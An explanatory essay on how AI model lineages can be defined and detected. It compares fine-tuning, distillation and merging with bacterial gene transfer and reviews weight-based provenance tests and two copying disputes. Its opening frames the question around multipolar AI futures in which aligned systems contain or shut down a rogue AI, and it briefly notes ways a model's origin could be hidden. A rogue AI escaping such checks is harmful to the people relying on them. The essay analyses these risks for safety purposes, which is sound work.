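# What counts as a distinct lineage when AI models are distilled, merged and fine-tuned

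## How bacteria and AI models inherit and exchange traits

Developers usually build AI models from existing ones. They train a published model further, average two together, or train a new model on text that an older one generated. The resulting models have ancestry, which researchers describe with terms borrowed from biology, such as parent, family, generation and lineage. A lineage is a line of organisms or models that descend from a common source. Deciding where one lineage ends and the next begins is simple for most animals. It is much harder for bacteria, which swap genes as well as dividing clonally, and AI models raise a similar difficulty.

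A hopeful claim about advanced AI depends on the answer. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), contrasts a future in which one system controls everything with a future in which many AIs of roughly equal power coexist for a long time. In the second future, a rogue system need not be a catastrophe, because the other AIs can contain it and shut it down if attack is no easier than defence and a large enough share of them are aligned, meaning that they act as people intend. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that a single aligned system is a single point of failure, because no other system could check it or take its place if its alignment turned out to be subtly wrong.

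Both arguments require a way to count distinct AIs. A spare part is useful only if it lacks the defect of the part it replaces, and ten thousand lightly modified copies of one flawed model may all carry the flaw. Millidge also distinguishes an "oligopoly" of a few AIs, which game theory can describe, from a population so large that the tools of economics and evolution describe it better. Whether a world is closer to the first or the second depends on what counts as a single AI.

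Counting files does not settle what makes a lineage distinct. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, catalogued 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a July 2025 snapshot of the same size, with about 3.02 million recorded parent-to-child links. If each model had at most one parent and each link were recorded once, there could not be more links than models. Models with several parents are rare in Laufer and colleagues' data, so some links are probably recorded more than once.

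Millidge had already compared AI systems to bacteria in an earlier post, *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*. It predicts that AI systems will multiply into economic niches much as bacteria do, and will pass one another code and weights, the numbers set by training that determine what a model does. The later essay adds that these exchanges could make the population more uniform. If so, many lineages could become few without any of them dying out.

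### Inheritance in bacteria

A bacterium reproduces by copying its DNA and splitting in two. Each daughter cell receives the whole genome, with perhaps a few copying errors. If bacteria got DNA only from their parents, their history would be a cleanly branching tree. But they also acquire it from other cells, through a process called horizontal gene transfer, which has three main routes.

In transformation, a cell takes up free DNA from its surroundings, often from nearby cells that have burst. *Bacterial evolution in the oral microbiome* likens this to scavenging. The cell first enters a temporary state called competence, in which it makes the machinery it needs. A retractable filament pulls the DNA to the surface, an enzyme reduces it to a single strand, and the cell imports that strand and splices it into its own chromosome. *Intragenomic conflicts with plasmids and chromosomal mobile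 genetic elements* describes transformation as the only known route of gene transfer that the recipient encodes and controls, though researchers have demonstrated it in relatively few species.

The second route is transduction, in which a virus assembling new particles inside a bacterium occasionally packages a piece of the host's DNA accidentally and delivers it to another cell. The third is conjugation, which requires direct contact. A donor cell passes DNA to its neighbour through a specialised structure. This DNA is often a plasmid, which copies itself separately from the chromosome and may carry genes for antibiotic resistance.

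How transferred DNA changes the recipient's genome matters more for the question of lineages than how it arrived. It may add a gene that the recipient never had, or it may replace a stretch of the recipient's DNA with a similar stretch from the donor, which is called homologous recombination. According to Shikov, Savina and colleagues (2023) in *Recombination in Bacterial Genomes*, the first process changes which genes a genome contains, while the second changes which variants of the shared genes it carries. (They use "horizontal gene transfer" only for the first, though most biologists use it for both.) Recombination can be a larger source of change than mutation. In some strains of *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, they report a recombination rate almost 100 times the mutation rate.

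Bacteria can acquire new genes from distant relatives, but homologous recombination requires similar sequences, so it happens mostly between close relatives.

Even within one named species, which bacteria can exchange DNA depends on the route and on the recipient's defences. Figueroa, Sabnis and colleagues (2026), in *Immune-deficient bacteria serve as gateways to genetic exchange and microbial evolution*, tried to move DNA into 27 strains of *Staphylococcus aureus* from eight clonal complexes, which are groups of strains with a recent common ancestor. One virus integrated readily into strains from the donor's own complex, but into only three of the others, and at less than a hundredth of the usual rate. Two of those three had lost a gene for an enzyme that cuts up foreign DNA, and they stopped accepting the virus when the researchers restored the gene. Other routes were more open, and one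 form of transduction carried pieces of chromosome into most of the strains.

### The species problem

The standard definition of an animal species, from the biologist Ernst Mayr, is a group of populations that interbreed with one another and not with outsiders. This definition fits bacteria poorly. They reproduce without mating, so under a strict reading every clone is its own species. But genes also move between clones, sometimes very distant ones, and if that counts as interbreeding, hardly any group is isolated. *Rapid Radiations Outweigh Reticulations During the Evolution of a 750-Million-Year-Old Lineage* (Pardo-De la Hoz, Haughland and colleagues, 2025) traces two long-running debates to the resulting mixed genomes, over whether bacterial history is tree-shaped and whether bacterial species are real.

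*Fuzzy species revisited* (Hanage, 2013) describes an attempt to separate species of the genus *Neisseria* by the sequences of seven basic genes. The method could not fully separate *N. meningitidis* from *N. lactamica*, because some strains carried a mosaic of sequences typical of both. Both species live in the human nose and throat, where they have ample chance to recombine. The gonococcus, which mostly lives elsewhere in the body, was clearly distinct. Hanage expects whole genomes to sharpen the boundaries, and warns against confusing a species definition, a working rule for sorting specimens, with a species concept, an account of what a species is. A definition can work well enough even while biologists dispute the concept.

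*Should Networks Supplant Tree Building?* (DeSalle and Riley, 2020) argues that bacterial descent can still be drawn as a tree despite gene transfer, though some biologists consider this hopeless. The data it collects support that argument, at least for most groups. In an analysis of 160 genomes, roughly one gene showed signs of transfer for every seven that did not. Trees built from many genes at once mostly agree with one another. A comparison of six *Escherichia coli* genomes found a common backbone with more than 98% similarity, interrupted by hundreds of stretches found only in particular strains. This evidence suggests that a bacterium has a main line of descent that biologists can usually recover, plus a good deal of genetic material from elsewhere.

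### How a model comes to be

A new model starts as an architecture, the plan of how its units connect, with random numbers for weights. During pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the training process compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this over an enormous body of text makes the weights useful. A model that begins this way has been trained from scratch and inherits no weights from another model. It may still inherit something from earlier models, because its training text can include text they wrote.

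Fine-tuning continues training an existing model, the base, on new data, usually with far less computing than the original training. The child inherits every weight from one parent, and the new training then changes the weights a little. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) formalises this as a function that takes one parent's weights and a new dataset and returns the child's weights. Applying the function repeatedly produces a tree with a pretrained model at the root. The formalism assumes that no intermediate model is missing, which a public repository cannot guarantee.

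Some variants take fewer resources to make. An adapter adds a small set of new weights beside the base model's, which stay unchanged. Quantization rounds the existing weights so that they take up less memory. In Laufer and colleagues' catalogue, one IBM base model had 18 children, of which five were fine-tunes and 13 were quantized versions. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had children of their own, yet the family reached 147 models over five generations.

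Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer gives the teacher many prompts, collects its answers, and trains the student to give similar ones. This doesn't require copying any weights, and the two models can have different architectures. A student can have several teachers. It can also start from a base model instead of random weights, in which case it gets its initial weights from one parent and learns from the outputs of another.

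Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. The simplest method averages them position by position, which works best when the parents are fine-tunes of the same base. Write $\theta_0$ for the base's weights and $\tau_i$ for the change that fine-tuning made in parent $i$. The average of $N$ parents is then

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tau_i .$$

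A change that only one parent carries therefore survives at $1/N$ of its original strength. To offset this, developers often replace $1/N$ with a scaling factor they choose. Merging is attractive because it can combine skills without further training. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) gives the example of merging a model that can code with one that speaks Japanese to produce a model that codes in Japanese. Crisostomi estimates that merges make up roughly 30% of the models on a Hugging Face leaderboard for open language models. Across all of Hugging Face, Laufer and colleagues found that merges are considerably rarer than other kinds of derivative.

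How outsiders can build on a model depends on whether its developer publishes the weights. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training and may publish one. Anyone can then fine-tune or merge that open-weight model. If the developer keeps the weights private and sells access through a chat window or a programming interface, outsiders can obtain only the model's outputs, so they can use it as a parent only through distillation.

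### The operations side by side

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) gives the most detailed list of matching terms in genetics and model-building, though its genetic terms come from population genetics in general and often from sexual species. The table below keeps to bacteria.

| Operation | Parents | What passes on | Nearest bacterial process |
|---|---|---|---|
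| Pretraining from random weights | None by weights; possibly many through model-written text | Outputs, if anything | None: every bacterium comes from another cell |
| Copying or quantizing a checkpoint | One | All the weights, exact or rounded | Division without mutation |
| Fine-tuning | One | All the weights, then altered | Division with mutation |
| Adding an adapter | One base | The base's weights, plus a small new set | Gain of a plasmid |
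| Distillation into a student with random weights | One or more teachers | Outputs | No close match; Gilestro treats the one-teacher case as asexual reproduction |
| Distillation into an existing model | One by weights, one or more by outputs | Both | Transformation |
| Merging | Two or more | Weights | Homologous recombination |

Some of these pairings are better than others. An adapter resembles a plasmid because it sits beside the main weights, and a developer can remove it without damaging them. Merging resembles homologous recombination because both act on matching positions. But a recombining bacterium keeps the old stretch of DNA or takes the new one, while averaging gives an intermediate value at every position. Gilestro compares averaging to blending inheritance, the pre-Mendelian idea that offspring are a mean of their parents. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin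 that under blending, a rare useful trait would halve at every cross until it vanished. The factor $1/N$ above has the same effect.

Distillation is the hardest to place. Gilestro's model of it treats a parent's knowledge as a set of items with different frequencies and the child's training data as a random sample of $n$ of them. The sampling alone loses rare items. If $H_0$ is the initial diversity, meaning the chance that two items drawn at random differ, then after $t$ generations the expected diversity is

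$$E[H_t] = H_0\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{t},$$

the textbook formula for genetic drift. With 200 samples a generation, about 61% of the diversity would remain after 100 generations. Real networks depart from the formula in both directions. An image generator that Gilestro retrained on its own drawings went from thirty kinds of handwritten digit to one within fifteen generations, much faster than drift predicts.

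That picture fits a student that starts without trained weights. A student that starts from a base model looks more like a competent bacterium, which keeps its own genome and controls its uptake of DNA shed by other cells. The analogy is loose, because the bacterium takes in a literal piece of the donor's genome, while the student learns from the teacher's answers, which contain none of the teacher's weights.

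### Where the comparison fails

Bacteria exchange only fragments of DNA, which their defences often destroy, whereas a weight file can be copied whole and without error any number of times. A developer can also bring back a checkpoint from years ago and train it or merge it with its own descendants, so an extinct lineage can be revived and distant generations can mix. Gilestro tried this with three small lineages that learned a new skill in each of six generations. Lineages that kept merging with their own ancestor from three generations back ended with a mean accuracy of 0.66, against 0.27 for lineages that kept merging with a contemporary. Lineages that never merged did better than both, at about 0.80. Crisostomi points to another kind of sharing that bacteria lack, a favourite example of Geoffrey Hinton's: identical copies of a model can train on different data at the same time and pool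 what they learn by averaging their updates.

Models also pass on what they acquire, because a child receives the weights that training changed in its parent. A bacterium's adjustments to its surroundings mostly die with it unless they are in its DNA. Lamarck proposed that living things inherit acquired characters, an idea biologists rejected, but models do inherit this way. In Gilestro's lineages, each child began from its parent's adapter and trained on 300 examples of a new skill and 150 examples of older ones. Where merging was not required, accuracy on the first skill a lineage learned rose slightly over the six generations, from 0.85 to 0.88.

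Bacterial mutations arise without regard to their usefulness, and a cell has little control over whose DNA it encounters. A developer, by contrast, chooses the base model, the data, the teacher and the merging partner, and can make many candidate merges and keep only the one that scores best. Laufer and colleagues found some sign of this in their family trees of models. Siblings resemble each other more than they resemble their parent, so the changes tend to run in the same direction. If the changes were random, siblings would move away from the parent independently, and each would be closer to the parent than to the other. This evidence comes from the descriptions attached to the models, such as licence, language and task, not the weights. It shows that developers relabel and repurpose models in similar ways, but not whether the models have also changed internally in similar ways.

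For counting lineages, distillation is the most important difference between AI models and bacteria. In bacteria, clonal descent and horizontal transfer both leave marks in DNA, and with enough genomes a biologist can hope to reconstruct either. In distillation, a student model can acquire a teacher's skills without receiving any of its weights. Tracing descent by weights and by behaviour can then give different family trees for the same model, and public records cover only some of these relations. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* draws on fine-tuning, merging, adapter and quantization relations but not distillation, so a student trained from scratch on a rival's answers would appear there as the founder of a new family.

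## The view that shared weights make a lineage

The simplest way to sort AI models into lineages is by where their weights came from. Two models belong to the same lineage if one started from the other's weights, or if both started from the weights of a common ancestor, regardless of what they do now or who runs them. A coding assistant and a chatbot built on the same base model therefore belong to the same lineage. Two chatbots that each began from their own random weights belong to different lineages, even if they give nearly the same answers.

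The main attraction of this view is that descent is a historical fact, whereas resemblance comes in degrees and varies with the questions one asks. A training run either began from Llama 2's weights or it did not, and no later training can change that. Outsiders can also test for descent when the weights are public. They often need to, because developers' records are patchy. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face document no parent.

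The safety arguments depend most on the claim that fine-tunes inherit their parent's flaws, which would make them poor checks on one another. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. Language models remember recent text better than older text, so a base model gives slightly higher probability to passages from late in its training. The paper tested whether more than 40 fine-tunes of the Pythia and OLMo models still showed this pattern. All but six did so clearly, with a chance of roughly one in 100 million or less that an unrelated model would show it as strongly. A separately trained Pythia model showed almost no trace of it. If fine-tuning preserves such an incidental pattern, it probably also preserves many flaws, at least those that nobody was trying to fix, but the experiment measured only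 memory and did not test for flaws.

### Ancestry when genes move sideways

This view is like classifying bacteria by ancestry, which gene transfer makes difficult. Taxonomists usually want a group to contain one ancestor and all its descendants, but different genes in the same bacterial cell can have different ancestors, so there may be no single ancestor.

Wright and Baum (2018), in *Exclusivity offers a sound yet practical species criterion for bacteria*, use a weaker requirement. A group is exclusive if its members are more closely related to one another than to any outsider. This needs only an average relatedness for each pair of genomes. They took 701 genomes from the Streptomycetaceae, a family known for producing antibiotics, and found 157 genes that every genome had. For each gene they built a family tree and measured the distance along its branches between every two strains. They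 then averaged the distances over the genes to get $d(i,j)$ for each pair, and gave every candidate group $G$ a score:

$$\text{exclusivity}(G) = \min_{i \in G,\; j \notin G} d(i,j) \;-\; \max_{i,k \in G} d(i,k).$$

A group's score is the shortest distance between a member and an outsider, minus the longest distance between two members. The group is exclusive if its score is positive. For example, if the nearest outsider is 0.06 from a member and the two most distant members are 0.04 apart, the score is 0.02 and the group is exclusive.

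The criterion copes with gene flow by averaging across genes. A transferred gene makes the recipient look close to the donor for that gene alone, which is one part in 157 of the average. If different genes come from different donors, their effects largely cancel. Transfer was common in this family. Wright and Baum estimate that the average branch of its tree gained about 608 genes and lost about 188. Even so, when they drew a second tree using only which other genes each strain had, 51% of its groups were exclusive when measured by the 157 shared genes. This is a demanding check because the two sets of genes do not overlap. Among 1,586 genomes of *Bacillus* the figure was 28%, mainly because many of those strains are so alike that their groups score close to zero.

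Exclusivity depends on the sample, a weakness that carries over to AI models. If a newly found strain falls between two groups, some members of each group can be closer to it than to the rest of their own group, and then neither group is exclusive. Wright and Baum tested how much this matters by drawing random subsets of the genomes they studied. The share of exclusive groups leveled off once a subset reached about 100 genomes, which suggests that new strains create exclusive groups about as fast as they break them.

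The second weakness, which is more serious for anyone who wants to count lineages, is that exclusive groups sit inside larger exclusive groups and nothing marks one level as the species. Exclusivity declined gradually as groups became broader, rather than appearing abruptly at the species level as earlier theory had suggested. Wright and Baum therefore define a species by convention, as the largest exclusive group whose members match at 96.5% of DNA letters over at least 60% of their genomes. That gives 372 species among the 701 genomes. In the same way, all the descendants of Llama 2 form a group, and so do all the descendants of Code Llama, which is itself a descendant of Llama 2. We can identify both groups from ancestry, but not which of them to count as one lineage.

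### Testing for a shared starting point

A family of AI models, unlike a bacterial lineage, has a clear beginning in the random starting weights of its first member. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use this to test statistically for shared descent. Their null hypothesis is that two models' weights are statistically independent, which follows if the models began from separate random initialisations. Only the starting weights count as random, so two models that began separately are independent in this sense even if they were trained on identical data or one was distilled from the other.

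The test depends on the numbering of a network's internal units being arbitrary. Each layer has thousands of units, and swapping unit 5 with unit 900, along with all their connections, changes the weight file but none of the model's answers. Random initialisation and ordinary training do not favour one numbering over another. So if two models are independent, unit 5 in the first has no more in common with unit 5 in the second than with unit 900. But if one model descends from the other, unit 5 in the child still resembles unit 5 in the parent, because the child inherited the numbering along with the weights.

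In the plainest version of the test, the researchers measure how similar the two models' weights are. They then renumber one model's units at random $T$ times and measure the similarity again each time. If $k$ of the renumbered copies are at least as similar to the other model as the original was, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{T+1}.$$

With 99 copies, the p-value cannot fall below 0.01. A faster version of the test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks how closely the pairing follows the original numbering. Standard statistics give the probability that independent models would show any given level of agreement, so this version needs no copies and can produce far smaller p-values.

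Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 public models with the same architecture as Llama 2's smallest version. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related. The faster version of the tests gave every related pair a p-value below about $10^{-307}$, too small for a computer's standard number format. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens (fragments of text) after starting from its parent's weights, more than a third of the number originally used to train Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues also trained two new models on the same data in the same way, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The tests found no sign of a relationship between these two models at any of four stages of training, so shared data alone does not produce a false match.

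Someone could hide a model's origin from these tests by renumbering its units before publishing it. Zhu and colleagues have a second test for that case. In many networks each unit has two sets of incoming weights and multiplies the results, so any renumbering has to move both sets together. The second test matches the units of two models using each set separately, then checks whether the two matchings agree. It still identified a Llama 2 descendant after the researchers replaced any one of its 32 blocks of such units with a newly trained substitute. Its p-values have no mathematical guarantee, although they behaved as they should on 141 unrelated pairs.

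### How Spanner measures distance

A test of independence shows only whether two models are related, but exclusivity depends on how closely they are related. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) proposes a distance that is computed from the weights alone and can compare models that differ in size and vocabulary.

It begins with quantities that do not change when someone renumbers the units. Let $u_j$ be the list of weights through which unit $j$ reads from the network, and $o_j$ the list through which it writes. For each layer of such units, Spanner computes

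$$M = \sum_j u_j\, o_j^{\top}.$$

Renumbering the units doesn't change $M$, because the order of the terms in a sum makes no difference. Doubling a unit's reading weights while halving its writing weights doesn't change $M$ either, because the two changes cancel. Spanner computes two more sums of this kind for these layers, and two for the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text.

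The entries of $M$ still refer to the model's private internal coordinates, and another model may use different ones, or a different number of them. So the next step expresses $M$ in terms of something both models have, which is the tokens in both vocabularies. Every model has a table $E$ that turns each token into internal coordinates on the way in, and a table $U$ that turns internal coordinates back into tokens on the way out. Spanner computes

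$$T = E\,M\,U^{\top},$$

a grid with one number for each pair of tokens. Roughly, each number reflects how strongly the layer would push the model towards writing one token after reading the other. If someone rotates the internal coordinates by a matrix $R$, then $E$ becomes $ER$, $U$ becomes $UR$ and $M$ becomes $R^{\top}MR$. Since $RR^{\top}$ is the identity, every $R$ in the product cancels and $T$ stays the same.

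In Ritch's main experiment, the models had 24,554 tokens in common, so each grid would have had about 600 million entries. Spanner compresses each grid to 16,384 numbers while roughly preserving comparisons between grids. Detection was almost as good with only 64 shared tokens, chosen at random.

After this each layer is a single long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. The span of a set of arrows is everything one can reach by adding and scaling them, as two arrows on a table span the tabletop. Spanner compares the span of one model's layers with that of the other's. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the matrices that project onto the two spans, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the spans' dimensions, the distance is the angle

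$$D(A,B) = \arccos\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{tr}(P_A P_B)}{\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}}\right).$$

The full method does this separately for attention layers and the other layers, then pools the results. The distance is 0 when the spans coincide and $\pi/2$, about 1.571, when they have nothing in common. If a developer deletes four of a model's 28 layers, the spans have 24 dimensions in common, so the fraction is $24/\sqrt{28 \times 24}$, or about 0.926, and the angle with that cosine is 0.388. Ritch made that edit to a real model and measured 0.388. Duplicating layers adds nothing to the span, and the distance measured in that case was zero apart from rounding error.

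To test whether the distance could identify related models, Ritch assembled 117 models from 34 documented lineages, including 83 pairs in which the child's training had started from the parent's weights. Ritch set the threshold so that it would wrongly count 1% of pairs from different laboratories as related, and Spanner found 82 of the 83 pairs. When pairs from the same laboratory with no documented relationship were added to the unrelated set, it found 94%. Using Spanner, one tree-building method exactly recovered 40 of 49 documented families, each consisting of a model and all its descendants.

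These results are good, but there are some limits on how far they generalise. Of the 117 models, 87 belong to Alibaba's Qwen series, and most are small by current standards. Ritch did not test the method against anyone trying to hide a model's origin. The distance is also symmetrical, so it doesn't show which of two models is the parent and which is the child.

### How long descent stays visible

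The pair Spanner missed was Llama-3.2-1B and its parent, Llama-3.1-8B. Meta made the smaller model by pruning the larger one (cutting out parts of it) and then training what was left by distillation. Ritch's comparison of distances by type of relationship may explain the miss. The overlap in the last column is the cosine of the median distance, and runs from 1 for identical spans to 0 for spans with nothing in common.

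| Relationship | Pairs | Median distance | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune and its base | 59 | 0.141 | 0.990 |
| Merge and one of its parents | 32 | 0.146 | 0.989 |
| Model pruned to a smaller width, and its original | 3 | 1.056 | 0.492 |
| Continued pretraining, and the model it started from | 9 | 1.441 | 0.129 |
| Pruning followed by distillation, and the original | 2 | 1.565 | 0.006 |
| Unrelated models from different laboratories | 2,625 | 1.568 | 0.003 |

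A typical fine-tune stays very close to its base model. Continued pretraining, which trains an existing model on a large amount of further general text, removes most of the overlap. After pruning and distillation, the distance is almost the same as between unrelated models. Unrelated models from the same laboratory also have a median of 1.568. The middle rows rest on very few pairs, and the nine cases of continued pretraining vary a good deal, but the overall pattern is consistent with distance measuring the amount of training since the split. Ritch tested this directly on checkpoints of one Pythia model and found that the square of the distance to the finished model closely followed the amount of training left, counted as the total size of the remaining steps. Biologists use mutations as a molecular clock in much the same way.

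That clock stops being useful once the distance nears its maximum, but other methods may still detect a relationship that Spanner no longer can. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, detected that Llama-3.2-1B descends from Llama-3.1-8B with a p-value of $10^{-6918}$. They also identified which of the parent's 32 layers had become the child's 16. Zhu and colleagues had already matched layers of the same two models by their own method.

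Zhang and Goldstein also explain why ancestry is so hard to erase. Some changes to a model's weights, such as a rotation of its internal coordinates, have no effect on its answers. Training adjusts weights to reduce errors, and these changes don't reduce errors, so the coordinates a model got from its random starting weights tend to be permanent. The argument is exact only for certain training methods. It does not strictly hold for Adam, the most common method, but the pattern persists in practice.

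Their method takes the token tables of two models and finds the rotation that best turns one into the other. For unrelated models this is a random rotation. For relatives it is close to no rotation at all, or to a mere reordering of the coordinates. A score $c$ measures how close it is to the best-fitting reordering. Against any one reordering, a random rotation scores somewhere around 0, give or take 1, while relatives have scores that grow in proportion to the number of coordinates $n$. The p-value is then roughly

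$$p \approx n!\; e^{-c^2/2},$$

where $n!$, the number of possible reorderings, corrects for having picked the best one.

One of their experiments shows how strong the effect is. They took a small Qwen model with 896 coordinates, replaced its token table with a new one that started at zero, and trained it on 12 billion tokens with a different vocabulary. The method found nothing after 1.6 billion tokens, but by the end $c$ was 325.9. The p-value was about $10^{-20806}$, even after multiplying by $896!$, which has more than 2,200 digits. The rest of the network still used the old coordinates, and training had evidently fitted the new table to them.

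Such numbers don't show that the models still have much in common. In another experiment, Zhang and Goldstein added random noise to the token tables of two models. When the noise was as large as the weights, the models' scores on a standard multiple-choice exam fell from just over 50% to about 26%, close to guessing, but the match with the undamaged originals was still above 99% of its maximum. A trace of ancestry can therefore remain after a model has lost the abilities it inherited, and presumably after it has lost the inherited flaws too.

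The claims that descent is permanent and that flaws travel with weights do not always support each other. They do for an ordinary fine-tune, which has an overlap of about 0.99 with its base, so it is reasonable to expect the same weaknesses in both unless someone has trained them away. After heavy retraining, the descent is just as certain but tells us much less about what the child inherited. Fine-tuning can also change or remove a model's alignment, as Ritch notes, so siblings may differ in the very respect that matters for safety.

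In an extreme case, Pythia's developers trained one model twice from the same random weights, once on the full dataset and once with duplicate passages removed. Ritch measured the distance between the two runs as 0 at the start, 1.46 after 4,000 steps and 1.55 at the end, after 143,000 steps. Zhang and Goldstein count any two models with the same random start as relatives, which makes these runs one lineage. But the runs inherited only random numbers, set before any training. For counting AIs that might fail together, it seems more sensible to treat shared weights as a common ancestor only if they had already been trained.

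### Two accusations of copying

Tests of descent have already featured in public disputes, where it has been hard to say what a high similarity score means. In July 2025 a group called HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. A mixture-of-experts model like Pangu contains many sub-networks and uses only some of them for each token. Developers can make one by copying parts of an ordinary model several times and training further, a method called upcycling. According to *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), Huawei made Pangu this way.

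They calculate the standard deviation of the weights in each of the four main matrices of every attention layer, which measures how widely the weights spread around their average. For each kind of matrix, the standard deviations from the first layer to the last form a curve. They rescale the curves to a common mean and spread, then correlate the two models' curves for each kind of matrix. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, which average 0.927.

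Huawei's research laboratory denied the allegation the next day. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* quotes its statement that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers ...". According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, Huawei also said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips and had licensed and marked all the open-source components in its code. By then HonestAGI's analysis had disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survived.

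How strongly a correlation of 0.927 suggests shared weights depends on what unrelated models score. Bin Adil and Aamir recall that people argued about the number for days before anyone made that comparison. Yoon and colleagues had compared twelve models, and most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, so 0.927 does stand out. Pairs within the Qwen series, however, ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, a spread that Yoon and colleagues regard as natural even among models with the same training infrastructure and methods. They also suggest that the curves partly reflect a model's architecture. If so, a developer who imitated Qwen's design and training recipe without copying its weights might also get a high score, though twelve models are too few to estimate how high.

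Zhang and Goldstein found that the method was right 99.6% of the time on a benchmark of known relationships. But that result is of little help in this case unless the benchmark included close imitations with separate weights. The correlation is best read as evidence of copying, though not proof. Zhang and Goldstein still list Pangu as a model of unclear origin.

The second accusation came in January 2026, when the head of Sionic AI, a South Korean start-up, alleged in an analysis on GitHub that another Korean company, Upstage, had derived its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. His main evidence was a similarity of 96.8% between the two models' normalisation weights, a small set of numbers that rescale signals between layers. Other developers then made the same comparison with models unrelated to either and found similarly high figures. Upstage also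 opened its training records to inspection.

A little arithmetic shows why the number meant so little. The measure was cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers. Normalisation weights are mostly positive and cluster around a typical value. Take two completely independent lists whose entries have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. Their expected cosine similarity is about

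$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + s^2}.$$

If the entries vary by about 18% around their mean, this comes to 0.968. Two unrelated models would therefore reach the disputed figure simply because their normalisation weights are about the same size. Ordinary weights are scattered on both sides of zero, so their mean $\mu$ is close to zero and independent lists of them have a similarity near zero. A similarity of 96.8% between two such lists would have been very strong evidence. Subtracting the mean from the normalisation weights first, as a correlation does, would also have removed the effect.

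The more often related models reach a given similarity score compared with unrelated ones, the stronger the score is as evidence of descent. In the Solar case, unrelated models routinely reached the score, so it was almost useless as evidence. In the Pangu case, unrelated models seldom came near it, but nobody had measured how seldom this happened among models of similar design. False matches also accumulate as the number of comparisons grows. At the setting where Spanner wrongly matches 1% of unrelated pairs, checking a new model against 1,000 unrelated models would produce about ten false matches. Bin Adil and Aamir designed their own tool to give no verdict when the evidence falls in a middle range, because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed match. The tool made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs.

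### Models with some borrowed parts

Both accusations assumed that a model was either copied or not, but South Korea soon had to judge one that was partly borrowed. Upstage and the internet company Naver were competing in a Ministry of Science and ICT programme to develop a national AI model. Naver's entry could handle images as well as text. Its vision encoder, the component that turns an image into numbers a language model can process, used weights from Qwen.

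The ministry allowed teams to use open-source technology but required them to start from newly initialised weights and do the training themselves. It excluded Naver in January 2026 for failing to meet this requirement. Naver argued that the encoder was a standard component, chosen for compatibility and efficiency, and that the company had developed the core of the model from scratch.

Naver did not deny where the encoder came from. The disagreement was over how much a model can borrow and still count as its developer's own. Bacteriologists face the same problem. Wright and Baum conclude that bacterial groups exist if one averages over the whole genome, but not if every gene has to give the same grouping. Naver's argument resembles the first standard, because the encoder is a small part of the model and the rest has a separate origin. The ministry applied something like the second, under which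 a single borrowed component disqualifies a model. Neither standard gets the ancestry wrong. A government has good reason to be strict if it wants to know whether its companies can build every part themselves, while averaging makes sense for a biologist who wants a usable classification.

Mixed ancestry is not rare among AI models, and comparing their weights part by part often reveals it. StripedHyena-Nous-7B has an unusual architecture, but some of its layers came from Mistral-7B. Zhu and colleagues tested the two models' components separately and found that the token table and some of the attention weights probably came from Mistral. A tool that compares only whole models can miss mixed ancestry. SOLAR-10.7B, an older Upstage model unconnected with the GLM dispute, consists of the first 24 layers of Mistral-7B followed by its last 24, with further training. Zhang and Goldstein's method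 recovered that layout exactly. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reported no match because it cannot yet align models with different numbers of layers.

Mixing goes further in merged models, where every weight is a blend. Ritch averaged the base and instruction-tuned versions of a Qwen model, which are 0.287 apart, and got a model between 0.143 and 0.146 from each. A merge is thus the AI counterpart of an intermediate strain, which can break up two exclusive groups. Suppose the fine-tunes of two base models form two small clusters, and someone averages a model from one with a model from the other. The merge may then be closer to each parent than that parent is to the other models in its cluster. Merging works best within a family, so for now it should mostly blur the divisions inside families rather than those between them.

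A merged model's weights can sometimes reveal how much each parent contributed. Bin Adil and Aamir treat the merged model as a weighted sum of its parents and look for the proportions that fit best. A direct fit fails because fine-tunes of one base are almost identical, so many mixtures fit equally well. They therefore require the proportions to add up to 1 and subtract the base model's weights. This leaves only the changes made by each parent's fine-tuning, which usually point in different directions. For Monarch-7B, the method gave 37%, 35% and 29% for the three parents, while the creator's published recipe was 36%, 34% and 30%. The method works only when the true parents are among the candidates. When a grandparent was listed in place of a missing parent, the fit gave it a 44% share in a model that was not a merge of the candidates.

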